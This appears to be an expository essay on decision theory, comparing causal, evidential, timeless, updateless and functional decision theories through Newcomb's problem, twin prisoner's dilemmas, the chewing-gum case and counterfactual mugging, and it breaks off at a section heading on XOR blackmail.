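# Timeless and Functional Decision Theory: When One Agent's Choice Depends on Another's Reasoning

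## Choices that are correlated but not causally connected

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is uncertain what will result from her choice. Its two leading theories are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). A follower of CDT chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, while a follower of EDT chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it. In everyday life they usually choose the same act. They choose differently when an agent's choice is correlated with something she cannot affect, such as the choice of another agent who reasons as she does. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory (2010) with such cases in mind, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) followed it with functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. Both newer theories are meant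 to improve on CDT and EDT.

### Expected utility

A decision problem consists of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the options open to the agent, and states are the ways the world might be in respects she doesn't control. An act and a state together fix exactly one outcome. For example, if the act is leaving the umbrella at home and the state is rain, the outcome is a wet walk. The agent's credence in a proposition is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly she believes it. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much she wants it, whether her wants are selfish or generous, good or bad. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, takes this framework from the philosopher James Joyce and adds that theorists disagree about how far the agent's control reaches, and so about what can count as a state.

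The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of the state that yields it. If utility equals the amount of money won, a lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 3. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT agree that an agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use as weights.

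The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he does not study. This is an argument from dominance (one act dominates another if it has the better outcome in every state). It fails here because studying makes passing more likely, so the weights given to passing and failing should depend on whether he studies. One traditional safeguard, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also requires, is to admit as states only propositions that are independent of the acts.

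But independence can be causal or evidential. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although the first toss has no effect on the second. The second toss is causally independent of the first but evidentially dependent on it. When a state is related to an act in this way, should the agent let her weights vary with the act or keep them fixed?

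### The two formulas

Write u(a, s) for the utility of the outcome that act a has in state s, and Σ for a sum over all the states. The expected utility of a is then, according to the two theories:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ Pr(s | a) × u(a, s)

CDT: EU(a) = Σ Pr(a □→ s) × u(a, s)

Pr(s | a) is an ordinary conditional probability, the agent's credence in "s and a" divided by her credence in a. It is undefined if she is certain that she will not do a, in which case followers of EDT drop a from the list of options. Pr(a □→ s) is her credence that s would obtain if she were to do a, where "would" has a causal sense. If she believes that a has no influence on s, Pr(a □→ s) equals her credence in s, even if a is evidence for or against s.

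The evidential theorist ranks acts by how good the news would be that she had performed them, and the causal theorist ranks them by what they would bring about. Robert Stalnaker proposed the causal formula in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. Lewis and Brian Skyrms later defined the states to include the causal facts, partly because it may be neither true nor false that an untossed coin would have landed heads. The causal formulas all lead to the same choice in cases like those below.

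### Vitamins

Greene and Levinstein, in *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides*, bring out the difference with a medical case. An agent wants to avoid kidney disease. She reads a report that people who take a daily multivitamin get the disease much less often than people who do not. The report also explains why, and the vitamins have no part in it: some people have a genetic predisposition that both protects them from the disease and causes them to take vitamins. Vitamins cost a little money, and she would much rather be healthy and slightly poorer than ill and slightly richer. She has no other way of finding out whether she has the predisposition. The utilities are these:

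| | She has the predisposition and stays healthy | She lacks it and falls ill |
|---|---|---|
| She takes vitamins | 9 | 0 |
| She does not | 10 | 1 |

Suppose her credence that she has the predisposition is 0.6 conditional on taking the vitamins and 0.4 conditional on not taking them. By the EDT formula, taking them has an expected utility of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 0 = 5.4, and not taking them has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, so an evidential theorist buys the vitamins.

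The causal theorist assigns the predisposition the same probability, p, whichever act she considers, because nothing she does now can change her genes. Taking vitamins is worth 9p, and not taking them is worth 10p + 1 × (1 − p) = 9p + 1. Not taking them is worth 1 more for every value of p, so she keeps her money.

Greene and Levinstein report that most philosophers side with the causal theorist here. The evidential theorist's advantage of 0.8 is good news about genes she already has or lacks, and the pills she buys don't make her any healthier. Some defenders of EDT reply that in real life, a predisposition of this kind would work through an inclination that the agent could notice in herself. Once she had noticed it, they argue, taking the pills would give her no further evidence, so by EDT too she should save her money. This reply, known as the tickle defence, challenges the assumption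 that she has no independent evidence about her predisposition. It does not change the verdict on the case as Greene and Levinstein describe it. If that verdict is right, an agent should ignore some correlations between acts and states.

### Newcomb's problem

Opinion on the same two formulas is much more evenly divided in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. An agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed which she will do. The opaque box contains the million if the predictor expected her to one-box, and it is empty if the predictor expected her to two-box. The contents will not change. Nozick said only that the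 prediction is almost certainly correct. Yudkowsky and Soares put the predictor's accuracy at 99 per cent, which makes the arithmetic easy.

The predictor's accuracy has to hold among one-boxers and among two-boxers separately, as Barnett notes. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always guesses "both boxes" will be right 99 per cent of the time, but his guesses will carry no information about anybody.

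By the EDT formula, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so the evidential theorist takes only the opaque box. The causal theorist again uses one fixed probability, p, that the opaque box is full. For her, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p, and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000p + 1,000 × (1 − p), or 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by exactly 1,000, whatever the prediction was. A more accurate predictor would not change her choice, because even with an infallible one, the million is either in the box or not, and taking both boxes would get her a thousand more in either case.

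For the evidential theorist, the predictor's accuracy does matter, but it only has to be slightly better than chance. Let q be the probability that the prediction is correct. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q, two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 × (1 − q) + 1,000q, and the two are equal when q = 0.5005. If the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, evidential theory recommends one-boxing, while causal theory still recommends two-boxing. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives the general rule that the break-even accuracy is (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. So the predictor's near-magical powers, which make the story hard to take seriously, are mostly unnecessary.

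Professional philosophers were split on the answer in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, with 39.0 per cent favouring two boxes and 31.2 per cent favouring one. This split is odd if one has agreed about the vitamins, because the arithmetic has the same form. In both cases, one act is worse by a fixed amount in every state but is correlated with the better state.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

No predictor is needed to produce the conflict. Greene and Levinstein put an agent named Aomame in one room and her psychological twin in another, with no way to communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. The payoffs to Aomame, in dollars, are:

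| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Aomame cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| Aomame defects | 10 | 1 |

Aomame and her twin face the same payoffs. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. They play once, and Aomame cares only about her own money.

If she follows CDT, she reasons that she cannot affect her twin's choice. Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. Her expected payoff is 5p dollars if she cooperates and 10p + (1 − p) dollars if she defects. Defecting gains her 4p + 1 dollars, which is between 1 and 5 for any p, so she defects. Her twin has gone through the same steps and almost certainly defects too, and each leaves with 1 dollar instead of the 5 they would each have received if both had cooperated.

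If she follows EDT, she treats her choice as evidence about her twin's. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident that they will choose alike. Then cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 and defecting has one of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, so she cooperates. With these payoffs, she cooperates only if her confidence that they will choose alike is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The threshold is this high because the reward for exploiting a cooperator is so large.

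Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. His argument removes the parts of Newcomb's story that make no difference to the decision. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could be used to predict the agent's choice. The best process of that kind is a simulation, in which a replica of the agent faces a replica of her predicament. The most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same position, such as a fellow prisoner. She may be a poor replica, but with a million and a thousand at stake, her choice only has to match the agent's slightly more than 50.05 per cent of the time for this to be a Newcomb problem.

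Lewis was a causal theorist, and he concluded that one should take the thousand in Newcomb's problem and defect in the prisoner's dilemma, however alike the two prisoners are. But his argument also makes it harder for causal theorists to dismiss the problem as a fantasy, since prisoner's dilemmas, unlike Newcomb's boxes, are, as he observed, "deplorably common in real life". Causal and evidential theorists don't disagree about all of them. An evidential theorist also defects when the other party is too unlike the agent or the temptation to defect is too great.

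### Causal graphs and intervention

A diagram shows what the three cases have in common. Barnett uses the graphical method of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. In this method, each node stands for a variable and each arrow for a direct causal influence. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to both her act and the prediction. Another arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the act each have an arrow to the outcome. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, but the two are correlated because the predisposition causes both.

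An agent can use such a graph in two ways. She can condition on an act, that is, treat it as something she has learned. Learning that she one-boxes, she infers backwards along the arrow that she probably has a one-boxing predisposition, and then forwards that the prediction was probably "one box" and the opaque box is probably full. That is EDT. Or she can intervene on the act: she fixes the variable at a chosen value, cuts every arrow that leads into it, recalculates whatever lies downstream, and leaves everything else as it was. With the arrow from the predisposition cut, nothing follows about the prediction, and the probability of a full box stays where it stood. Pearl writes this operation as do(ACT = a), and with it the CDT formula becomes a sum over outcomes o:

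EU(a) = Σ Pr(o | do(ACT = a)) × u(o)

In the causal graph for Vitamins, a genetic predisposition leads both to taking the pills and to good health. In the graph for the twins, whatever made them so alike influences both of their choices. All three graphs therefore have a common cause that affects both the agent's act and something she cares about. A causal theorist intervenes on the act, which cuts its link to the common cause, so she skips the vitamins, takes both boxes and defects. An evidential theorist conditions on the act, which leaves that link in place, so she buys the vitamins, takes one box and cooperates. Neither theory supports both skipping the vitamins and cooperating with the twin.

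### Which dependencies count

Greene and Levinstein think CDT is "too spartan" about which correlations matter and EDT is "too generous". Kment makes a similar complaint in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, using different examples. He takes Newcomb cases to support CDT and other cases, due to Arif Ahmed, to support EDT, and concludes that getting all of them right takes a new account. Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the choice between the theories.

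An agent therefore needs a reason to treat her twin differently from her genes. Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists all evaluate an act by letting some things vary with it and holding the rest fixed. They disagree about which act-state dependences an agent should count when she chooses, where an act-state dependence is any relation by which the state of the world varies with what she does. Causal theorists count only causal dependences, while evidential theorists count every dependence that shows up in her conditional credences. Functional theorists count causal links and also the link between agents who reason by the same procedure, which Greene and Levinstein then carry over into ethics.

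## Timeless decision theory: choosing as the output of a computation

An agent who follows timeless decision theory (TDT) treats her twin's choice as varying with her own, but her genes as fixed. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) gets this result mainly by changing the causal graph. He argues that the usual graph of Newcomb's problem omits the output of the agent's decision computation, and that an agent who includes it can intervene there instead of on her act.

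### Two calculators

His argument starts with a case that involves no decision. One calculator is in Mongolia and another on Neptune, and both are about to multiply 678 by 987. No signal could pass between them before the answers appear. An observer has inspected both machines, transistor by transistor, and is satisfied that they work. She hasn't done the multiplication, but a trustworthy source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each a probability of one half.

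She might gladly pay 1 dollar for a ticket that pays 10 dollars if the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186, and the same for a ticket that pays 10 dollars if the one on Neptune shows 669,168. But she would not pay even 10 cents for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if both happen, because she expects the two calculators to show the same number. If the two displays were independent, that ticket would be worth 25 dollars.

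This is a problem for a graph that contains only physical nodes. Causal graphs rely on the Markov condition, which says that once you know a variable's direct causes, nothing except its own effects carries further information about it. This holds if the background factors left out of the graph are independent of one another, which is how Yudkowsky states the condition. Ordinary correlations satisfy it once the graph is complete. Suppose someone rolls a die, seals copies of the result in two envelopes and sends them to Mongolia and Neptune, where each recipient adds a die roll of his own. The two sums are correlated, but the correlation vanishes for anyone who knows the number in the envelopes. The observer of the calculators knows everything about the physical history of both machines that could affect their displays, so by the Markov condition the displays should be independent for her,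 but they are still correlated.

To fix this, Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the computation, with an arrow to each display. The observer cannot see the node's value directly, but she can infer it from the Mongolian display and then infer what the other display shows. He denies that this commits him to the view that numbers exist somewhere and act on transistors. The node represents her ignorance of a logical fact, which the graph treats like ignorance of a common cause. An observer who knew all the logical consequences of her beliefs would not need the node.

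So far the argument concerns only what to believe. Yudkowsky points out that you can use such graphs to work out probabilities without accepting his advice about how to choose.

### From calculators to decisions

Deciding is a physical process that carries out a computation. Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Andy, whose mind runs on hardware that the predictor can copy exactly. At seven in the morning, the predictor copies Andy and runs the copy through Newcomb's problem. If the copy takes only the opaque box, the predictor puts a million dollars in Andy's opaque box. Andy makes his own choice at eight. Suppose an onlooker examined Andy completely at seven but could not work out what he would do. She would still expect Andy and the copy to choose alike. To represent this, her causal graph needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to the copy's choice and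 another to Andy's.

Bob, a causal decision theorist, has watched a thousand of these games. Whenever a player takes one box, Bob correctly expects it to contain a million. When his own turn comes, he intervenes on his act, and so reasons from a graph in which the contents of the box are unrelated to what he does. Yudkowsky objects that Bob has abandoned the model that predicted the last thousand games merely because he is now the player. Yudkowsky also objects that Bob, to work out what would happen if he took one box, imagines a world in which two faithful runs of the same computation return different results, even though he can see that such a world is impossible.

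But TDT also requires an agent to imagine impossible things. If Andy's computation in fact returns "both boxes", then the supposition that it returns "one box" is a counterlogical, meaning that it is logically false. Yudkowsky's defence is that Andy doesn't yet know which supposition is the impossible one. In the same way, a mathematician can reason about what would follow from a conjecture that later turns out to be false. This defence works only until Andy has finished deciding. Bob, by contrast, already knows that the world he imagines is impossible.

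### The procedure

A blog post from the year before, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), puts the theory in one sentence, which begins: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The sentence goes on to include every other instance and simulation of that computation. In steps, the agent does this:

1. She draws the causal graph of her situation.
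2. She adds a node for the output of the computation that her deciding carries out, with an arrow to every place where someone or something carries it out: her own act, a simulation of her, a twin.
3. She conditions on what she knows, including the initial state of her own computation (her aims, her information and her way of reasoning).
4. She sets the new node to each available output in turn, lets the change spread along the arrows that lead away from it, and leaves the rest of the graph alone.
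5. She compares the expected utilities and returns the output with the highest.

As a formula, with K for what she knows about the rest of the universe and the sum running over outcomes o:

TDT: EU(a) = Σ Pr(this computation returns a □→ o | K) × u(o)

This resembles the CDT formula, except that the supposition concerns the result of a computation rather than a single physical act.

In Andy's case, setting the node to "one box" makes both Andy and the copy take one box, so the opaque box is full and he receives 1,000,000 dollars. Setting it to "both boxes" makes each of them take both boxes, and he receives 1,000 dollars. He therefore takes one box. The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way if the twin carries out the same computation. One output makes both cooperate and the other makes both defect, so a follower of TDT cooperates. Yudkowsky presents this as a formal version of Douglas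 Hofstadter's "superrationality".

Most predictors would not run an exact copy of the agent's computation. For these, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. In Newcomb's problem, this gives the same expected utilities as EDT. He calls the device somewhat ad hoc. In thought experiments, the story specifies the graph, but he acknowledges in the 2009 post that the theory lacks a general method for drawing it when one computation is only loosely related to another, or when one agent reasons about another without simulating her.

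### The chewing-gum case

The same procedure has to ignore correlations like the one between vitamins and healthy kidneys. Yudkowsky tests it on a case about chewing gum. A study finds that 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10 per cent of people who don't chew it. A second study explains the difference. Most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, which makes people prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, while the gum itself helps to kill the bacteria responsible. The death rates are:

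| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

(These figures don't quite fit the first study, since no mixture of 89 and 8 per cent can average 90, but the case doesn't depend on this.)

Unlike the vitamins, the gum lowers the risk of death, by 10 percentage points for people with the gene and by 3 for people without it, so a causal theorist chews it. An evidential theorist treats her own chewing as evidence that she has the gene. If 95 per cent of chewers and 5 per cent of non-chewers have the gene, her risk of death is about 85 per cent conditional on chewing and 15 per cent conditional on not chewing, so she doesn't chew the gum.

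A follower of TDT draws one arrow from the gene to the abscesses and another from the gene to whatever inclines her to chew, such as a taste for gum. That taste is part of the initial state of her computation. Nobody is simulating her, so the only arrow from the computation's output leads to her own chewing. The probability that she has the gene is the same whether she sets the output to "chew" or "don't chew", and chewing helps her throat, so she chews.

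This also explains why she should treat her twin differently from her genes. Both are correlated with what she does, but her twin's choice results from the computation, whereas her genes influence the computation.

Cutting the arrows into her act is enough to stop her choice from altering the probability of the gene, and this is how CDT arrives at the same answer. She needs the third step, in which she conditions on her own initial state, to account for what she notices about herself. If she notices a strong desire for gum, she should treat it as evidence that she has the gene. The third step has her take in this evidence before she compares her options, so it affects both equally. In the 2009 post's example of what can go wrong without this step, a man who is going to take both boxes reasons only from the graph with the arrows cut. He goes on believing that his opaque box has an average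 chance of containing the million, when the chance is actually lower.

The tickle defence of EDT also relies on an agent taking in evidence about herself before choosing. The philosopher Ellery Eells extended that defence to cover the evidence an agent gets from her own tentative decisions, and concluded that an evidential theorist would then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Under TDT, self-knowledge doesn't remove the link between an agent's choice and the prediction. She may know her own initial state in full and still not know what her computation will return, just as the observer knew everything about the calculators except the answer.

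### Reflective consistency

Yudkowsky uses a standard he calls reflective consistency to defend a theory that tells an agent both to take one box and to chew the gum. A decision rule fails this standard if an agent who follows it would wish she had a different rule.

CDT fails in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a causal theorist learns on Monday that a predictor will examine her on Wednesday and offer her the boxes on Friday. If she could change her decision rule on Monday so that she takes only one box, this would cause the predictor to fill that box. By her own causal reasoning, changing the rule is worth 1,000,000 dollars and keeping it is worth 1,000. She may even have a reason to avoid free information. In another version, there is a 10 per cent chance that the predictor will wait and fill the box after seeing her choice. While she doesn't know whether he will wait, she plans to take one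 box, because a 10 per cent chance of causing a million is worth more than a thousand. If a friend offers to tell her, before the predictor acts, whether he will wait, she should refuse to listen, because she would probably hear that he won't, and then she would take both boxes and get only 1,000.

EDT fails in a problem that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random, without saying which. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive a million dollars, and everyone who then eats vanilla ice cream will receive a thousand. Of the people who ate chocolate ice cream, 90 per cent had drunk the chocolate soda, and of those who ate vanilla, 90 per cent had drunk the vanilla soda. After drinking her soda, a follower of EDT eats chocolate, because this is evidence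 that she will get the million. But if she could commit before drinking, she would commit to vanilla, since a choice made then is no evidence of which soda she will be given. A follower of TDT eats vanilla whether she decides before or after drinking, because the soda, like the gene, affects her decision but isn't affected by it.

Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who was right 90 per cent of the time. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, one after first saying chocolate. He acknowledges that the sample is small, but the answers suggest that people who take one box are not always reasoning as evidential theorists do.

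### Decision-determined problems

An agent can have good reason to wish for a different decision rule even if nothing is wrong with hers. Suppose a superintelligence that can read her thoughts will kill her daughter unless she picks one of two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. Anyone who normally chooses by consequences would want to change her rule for the occasion, but this hardly shows that choosing alphabetically is rational. Yudkowsky therefore applies his standard only to what he calls decision-determined problems. In these, the outcome may depend on what the agent chooses or is going to choose, but on no other fact about her, including how she arrives at the choice.

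Newcomb's problem meets this condition if the predictor cares only about which boxes the agent will take. Nozick's original version doesn't, because his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin. The chewing-gum case doesn't meet it either, because the gene endangers its carriers whatever they choose, so a better decision rule isn't why people who avoid gum live longer.

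On decision-determined problems, an agent can do as well as anyone by working out the expected result of being an agent who makes each choice, then making the choice with the best result. Yudkowsky calls an agent who does this Gloria. CDT agents do equally well on a narrower class, the action-determined problems, in which the outcome depends only on acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky intends TDT to give Gloria's answers on the wider class and CDT's answers on the narrower one, and to apply to other problems too.

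A causal theorist can object that Yudkowsky has chosen the class of problems to suit his own theory. Gibbard and Harper had already said that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Yudkowsky himself states the objection more generally. On this view, people make decisions to bring about good results through their acts, and a problem in which the process of deciding has other effects is as artificial as one in which people are paid to believe that the sky is green. The action-determined problems are then the fair ones, and no theory does better on them than CDT.

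He replies with a case from Derek Parfit, adding figures. A man is stranded in the desert, and a selfish driver can rescue him at a cost of $20. The man promises to pay $100 when he gets home, but by then he will have no selfish reason to do so. If he is not going to pay, and the driver can see this in his face, the driver leaves him there. The driver only wants a profit and isn't punishing anyone for being rational. He doesn't have to be a perfect judge of character, either. If other people's treatment of an agent depends even slightly on what she is going to do (Yudkowsky's figure is 0.0001), CDT gets her expected utilities slightly wrong. And because every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, she loses nothing by adopting a rule that handles all decision-determined problems.

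This is a good answer to the charge that such problems are artificial, but a weaker defence of Yudkowsky's restriction, because he admits that the hitchhiker's problem is not strictly decision-determined. Some people blush more easily than others, and some sincerely believe they will pay and then don't. Gloria's method is therefore not guaranteed to do best in the case meant to show its importance. Yudkowsky claims only that a causal theorist who expects to meet such problems would want a different rule, not that he has proved her irrational.

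An early comment on the 2009 post shows why the restriction matters. Someone must submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against programs that run TDT and can read its code. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets nothing. Each TDT program is equally likely to meet another TDT program or the submitted one. If the submitted program runs CDT, it will defect, but the TDT programs still do better by cooperating, with an expected payoff of 2.5 instead of 1. The CDT program therefore gets 6, whereas a TDT program in its place would have got 5, so a person who follows TDT would submit CDT. The reply in the thread was that this case lies outside the permitted class, because the other programs respond to how the submitted program decides and not just to what it does. The reply is correct, but it means that TDT's reflective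 consistency is limited to the problems for which Yudkowsky claimed it.

### Updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky's post was partly a follow-up to *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), the first statement of what became updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an artificial agent. The algorithm receives an input, consisting of all the agent's memories and observations, and must return an output. The world is a program, or one of several possible programs, that runs the algorithm at various points. For each possible output, the algorithm computes how each program would run if it returned that output to that input. It weights the results by the programs' prior probabilities and returns the output with the best overall result.

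It doesn't first rule out the programs that conflict with what the agent has observed. In most situations this makes no difference. Suppose an urn starts with 5 red balls and 5 white, and before each draw the agent must state the probability that the ball will be red. After one red ball, the best answer is 4/9, just as if she had updated, because what she says after seeing a red ball affects her score only in the cases where the first ball was red.

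It does make a difference in counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, he gives her 10,000, but only if he has predicted that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and he asks for the money. (Dai's own program has heads and tails the other way round.)

An agent who updates now gives heads a probability of 0. Paying will cost her 100 and refusing will cost her nothing, so she refuses. A follower of UDT still gives heads a probability of one half when she compares her options:

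Pay: 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = 4,950

Refuse: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

She pays. This is the better choice even if the predictor isn't very accurate, as long as paying raises the chance of the reward on heads by more than one percentage point.

Followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay, and so does a follower of TDT if she conditions on what she has seen. She can recognise that her output also determines what the predictor would have done on heads, but the coin does not depend on her computation, so it is still tails when she supposes a different output. The hitchhiker's case differs because his rescue depends on his decision. Once home, he can still reason that if his computation returned "don't pay", the driver would have left him in the desert. TDT can therefore recommend paying the driver, as Yudkowsky's post says it does, without recommending payment in counterfactual mugging.

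Before the toss, however, a follower of TDT would want to be someone who pays, since this is worth 4,950 to her. She would therefore want a different decision rule, at least for this occasion. Read strictly, Yudkowsky's definition keeps the case from counting against her, because a decision-determined problem may refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces, and on heads nobody asks her to pay. But the 2009 post concedes that Dai and Vladimir Nesov may have solved a problem that TDT leaves open.

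The obvious objection to paying is that she knows the coin has landed tails, so she is giving up 100 dollars for a prize she knows she will never receive. A defender of UDT can answer that paying was the better policy before the toss, and that she should not need to bind herself in advance to carry it out. The two sides disagree about whether she should still choose by her prior probabilities once she knows more.

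In Dai's original proposal, the agent selects an output only for the input she has received. This can fail when several copies of her have to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1 and another sees 2, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. Neither can choose a button without assuming something about what the other will do. In February 2010 Dai revised the theory in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*. The agent now selects a whole policy, such as "left on 1, right on 2", by its expected utility from the prior, and then looks up what the policy prescribes for her input. The two versions agree in counterfactual mugging, since the agent has to respond to only one input.

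Yudkowsky and Soares later described FDT as a successor to TDT and a generalisation of UDT. They kept TDT's causal graph, which has a node for the output of the agent's decision computation, and its method of intervening on that node. They also followed UDT in treating observations as inputs to the decision function, so that an agent evaluates each output without first conditioning on what she has seen.

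## Functional decision theory and subjunctive dependence

An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of her decision function would yield the best outcome, taking into account every place where someone or something computes that function. Yudkowsky and Soares set out the theory in 2017. Soares and Levinstein presented it at a philosophy conference that year in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and published a revised version of the paper under the same title in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. Both papers rely on a relation called subjunctive dependence. FDT is meant to use subjunctive dependence in the way that causal decision theory (CDT) uses causal dependence.

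### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence as a relation that holds "when two physical systems are computing the same function", in which case their behaviours subjunctively depend on that function. For example, if a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune compute the same product, both would show a different number if the product were different. Their displays would match even if the calculators had no shared history, such as if humans built one and aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently built the other.

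Strictly, the definition covers only systems that compute the same function, but Yudkowsky and Soares use the term more widely. They imagine a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator shows, without doing the sum herself. What she writes depends causally on the display. It also depends subjunctively on the display, because she would have written something else if the calculator had shown a different result. They therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. In this wider sense, a thing subjunctively depends on a function if it would be different if the function's output were different.

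Two things can be correlated without being subjunctively dependent. Suppose a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the one in Paris had been green, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink.

A predictor can depend on an agent's decision function without running a copy of it. She may use a mental model of the agent or notes on paper, and her mistakes weaken the dependence without removing it. Accuracy alone doesn't create this dependence. The journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a Newcomb predictor who looks only at eye colour, in a world where 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this also takes both boxes, since the prediction would have been the same whatever her decision function's output.

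### The three formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares write the theories as functions that take in what the agent believes and return an act. Each returns the act a for which the quantity on the right is highest:

EDT(P, x): E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT(P, G, x): E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x): E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's credence function, and x is what she has observed. OBS and ACT are the variables in her model for her observation and her physical act. V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value under the suppositions after the bar. G is a graph of dependencies, which are only causal for a causal theorist but also logical and mathematical for a functional theorist. The operator do denotes an intervention in Pearl's sense.

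FDT appears on both sides of the last formula. On the left, it stands for the calculation that returns an act, and on the right, it names a variable in the agent's model that represents the calculation's output. The agent wants to know what would happen under each possible decision, and she decides by evaluating this formula, so the variable she sets must be the formula's own output.

She can avoid circularity by using a variable for the output and giving it each possible value in turn, so she doesn't need to know the output before she calculates it. A technical difficulty remains, because the variable's name refers to P and G, which themselves contain the variable. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem (1938) solves this by showing how to construct objects that contain accurate descriptions of themselves, much as a programmer can write a program that prints its own code.

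Unlike a CDT agent, an FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function instead of on her act, and she doesn't condition on what she has observed. She uses her observation x to identify which output to set, namely the function's response to x. If everything correlated with her act is an effect of it, all three theories recommend the same act.

FDT's weak point is its graph. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that could suppose any logical sentence true, so that one could ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define one, so they require the agent to have the right graph from the start. Pearl explained how to discover causal structure by observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical structure. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

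They also considered avoiding counterlogicals (suppositions that a fixed computation returns something other than what it does return) by asking what would happen if the agent used a different decision function. But the predictor has predicted the function she actually uses, so to make the prediction match her choice, she would have to suppose that this function behaved like the other one, which is also a counterlogical.

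### Twins, voters and gym-goers

In the twin prisoner's dilemma with Greene and Levinstein's payoffs, Aomame and her twin compute the same function from the same inputs. If Aomame sets its output to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets 5 dollars. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets 1 dollar. Under FDT, she compares only these two payoffs, so she cooperates. Getting 10 or 0 dollars would require the function to return different outputs for the same inputs. If her twin matched her only 99 per cent of the time, she would calculate the same expected payoffs as an evidential decision theorist.

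Yudkowsky and Soares extend this reasoning to larger groups. Ten people can each pay 1,000 dollars to vote, and each receives 1,000,000 dollars if all ten vote. Causal theorists who expect the others to stay at home will do the same, whereas functional theorists who know that all ten reason alike will vote, even if they don't care about one another's welfare.

Functional decision theory also applies to one person's choices over time. In one example, getting fit is worth 1,000,000 to a woman and requires a few dozen visits to the gym, while each visit she skips is worth 1,000. A causal theorist skips today, because today's visit won't make her go next week. A functional theorist reasons that next week she will face the same decision and settle it in the same way, so she goes. This reasoning relies on the strong assumption that no relevant difference will arise between the two weeks.

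### XOR blackmail

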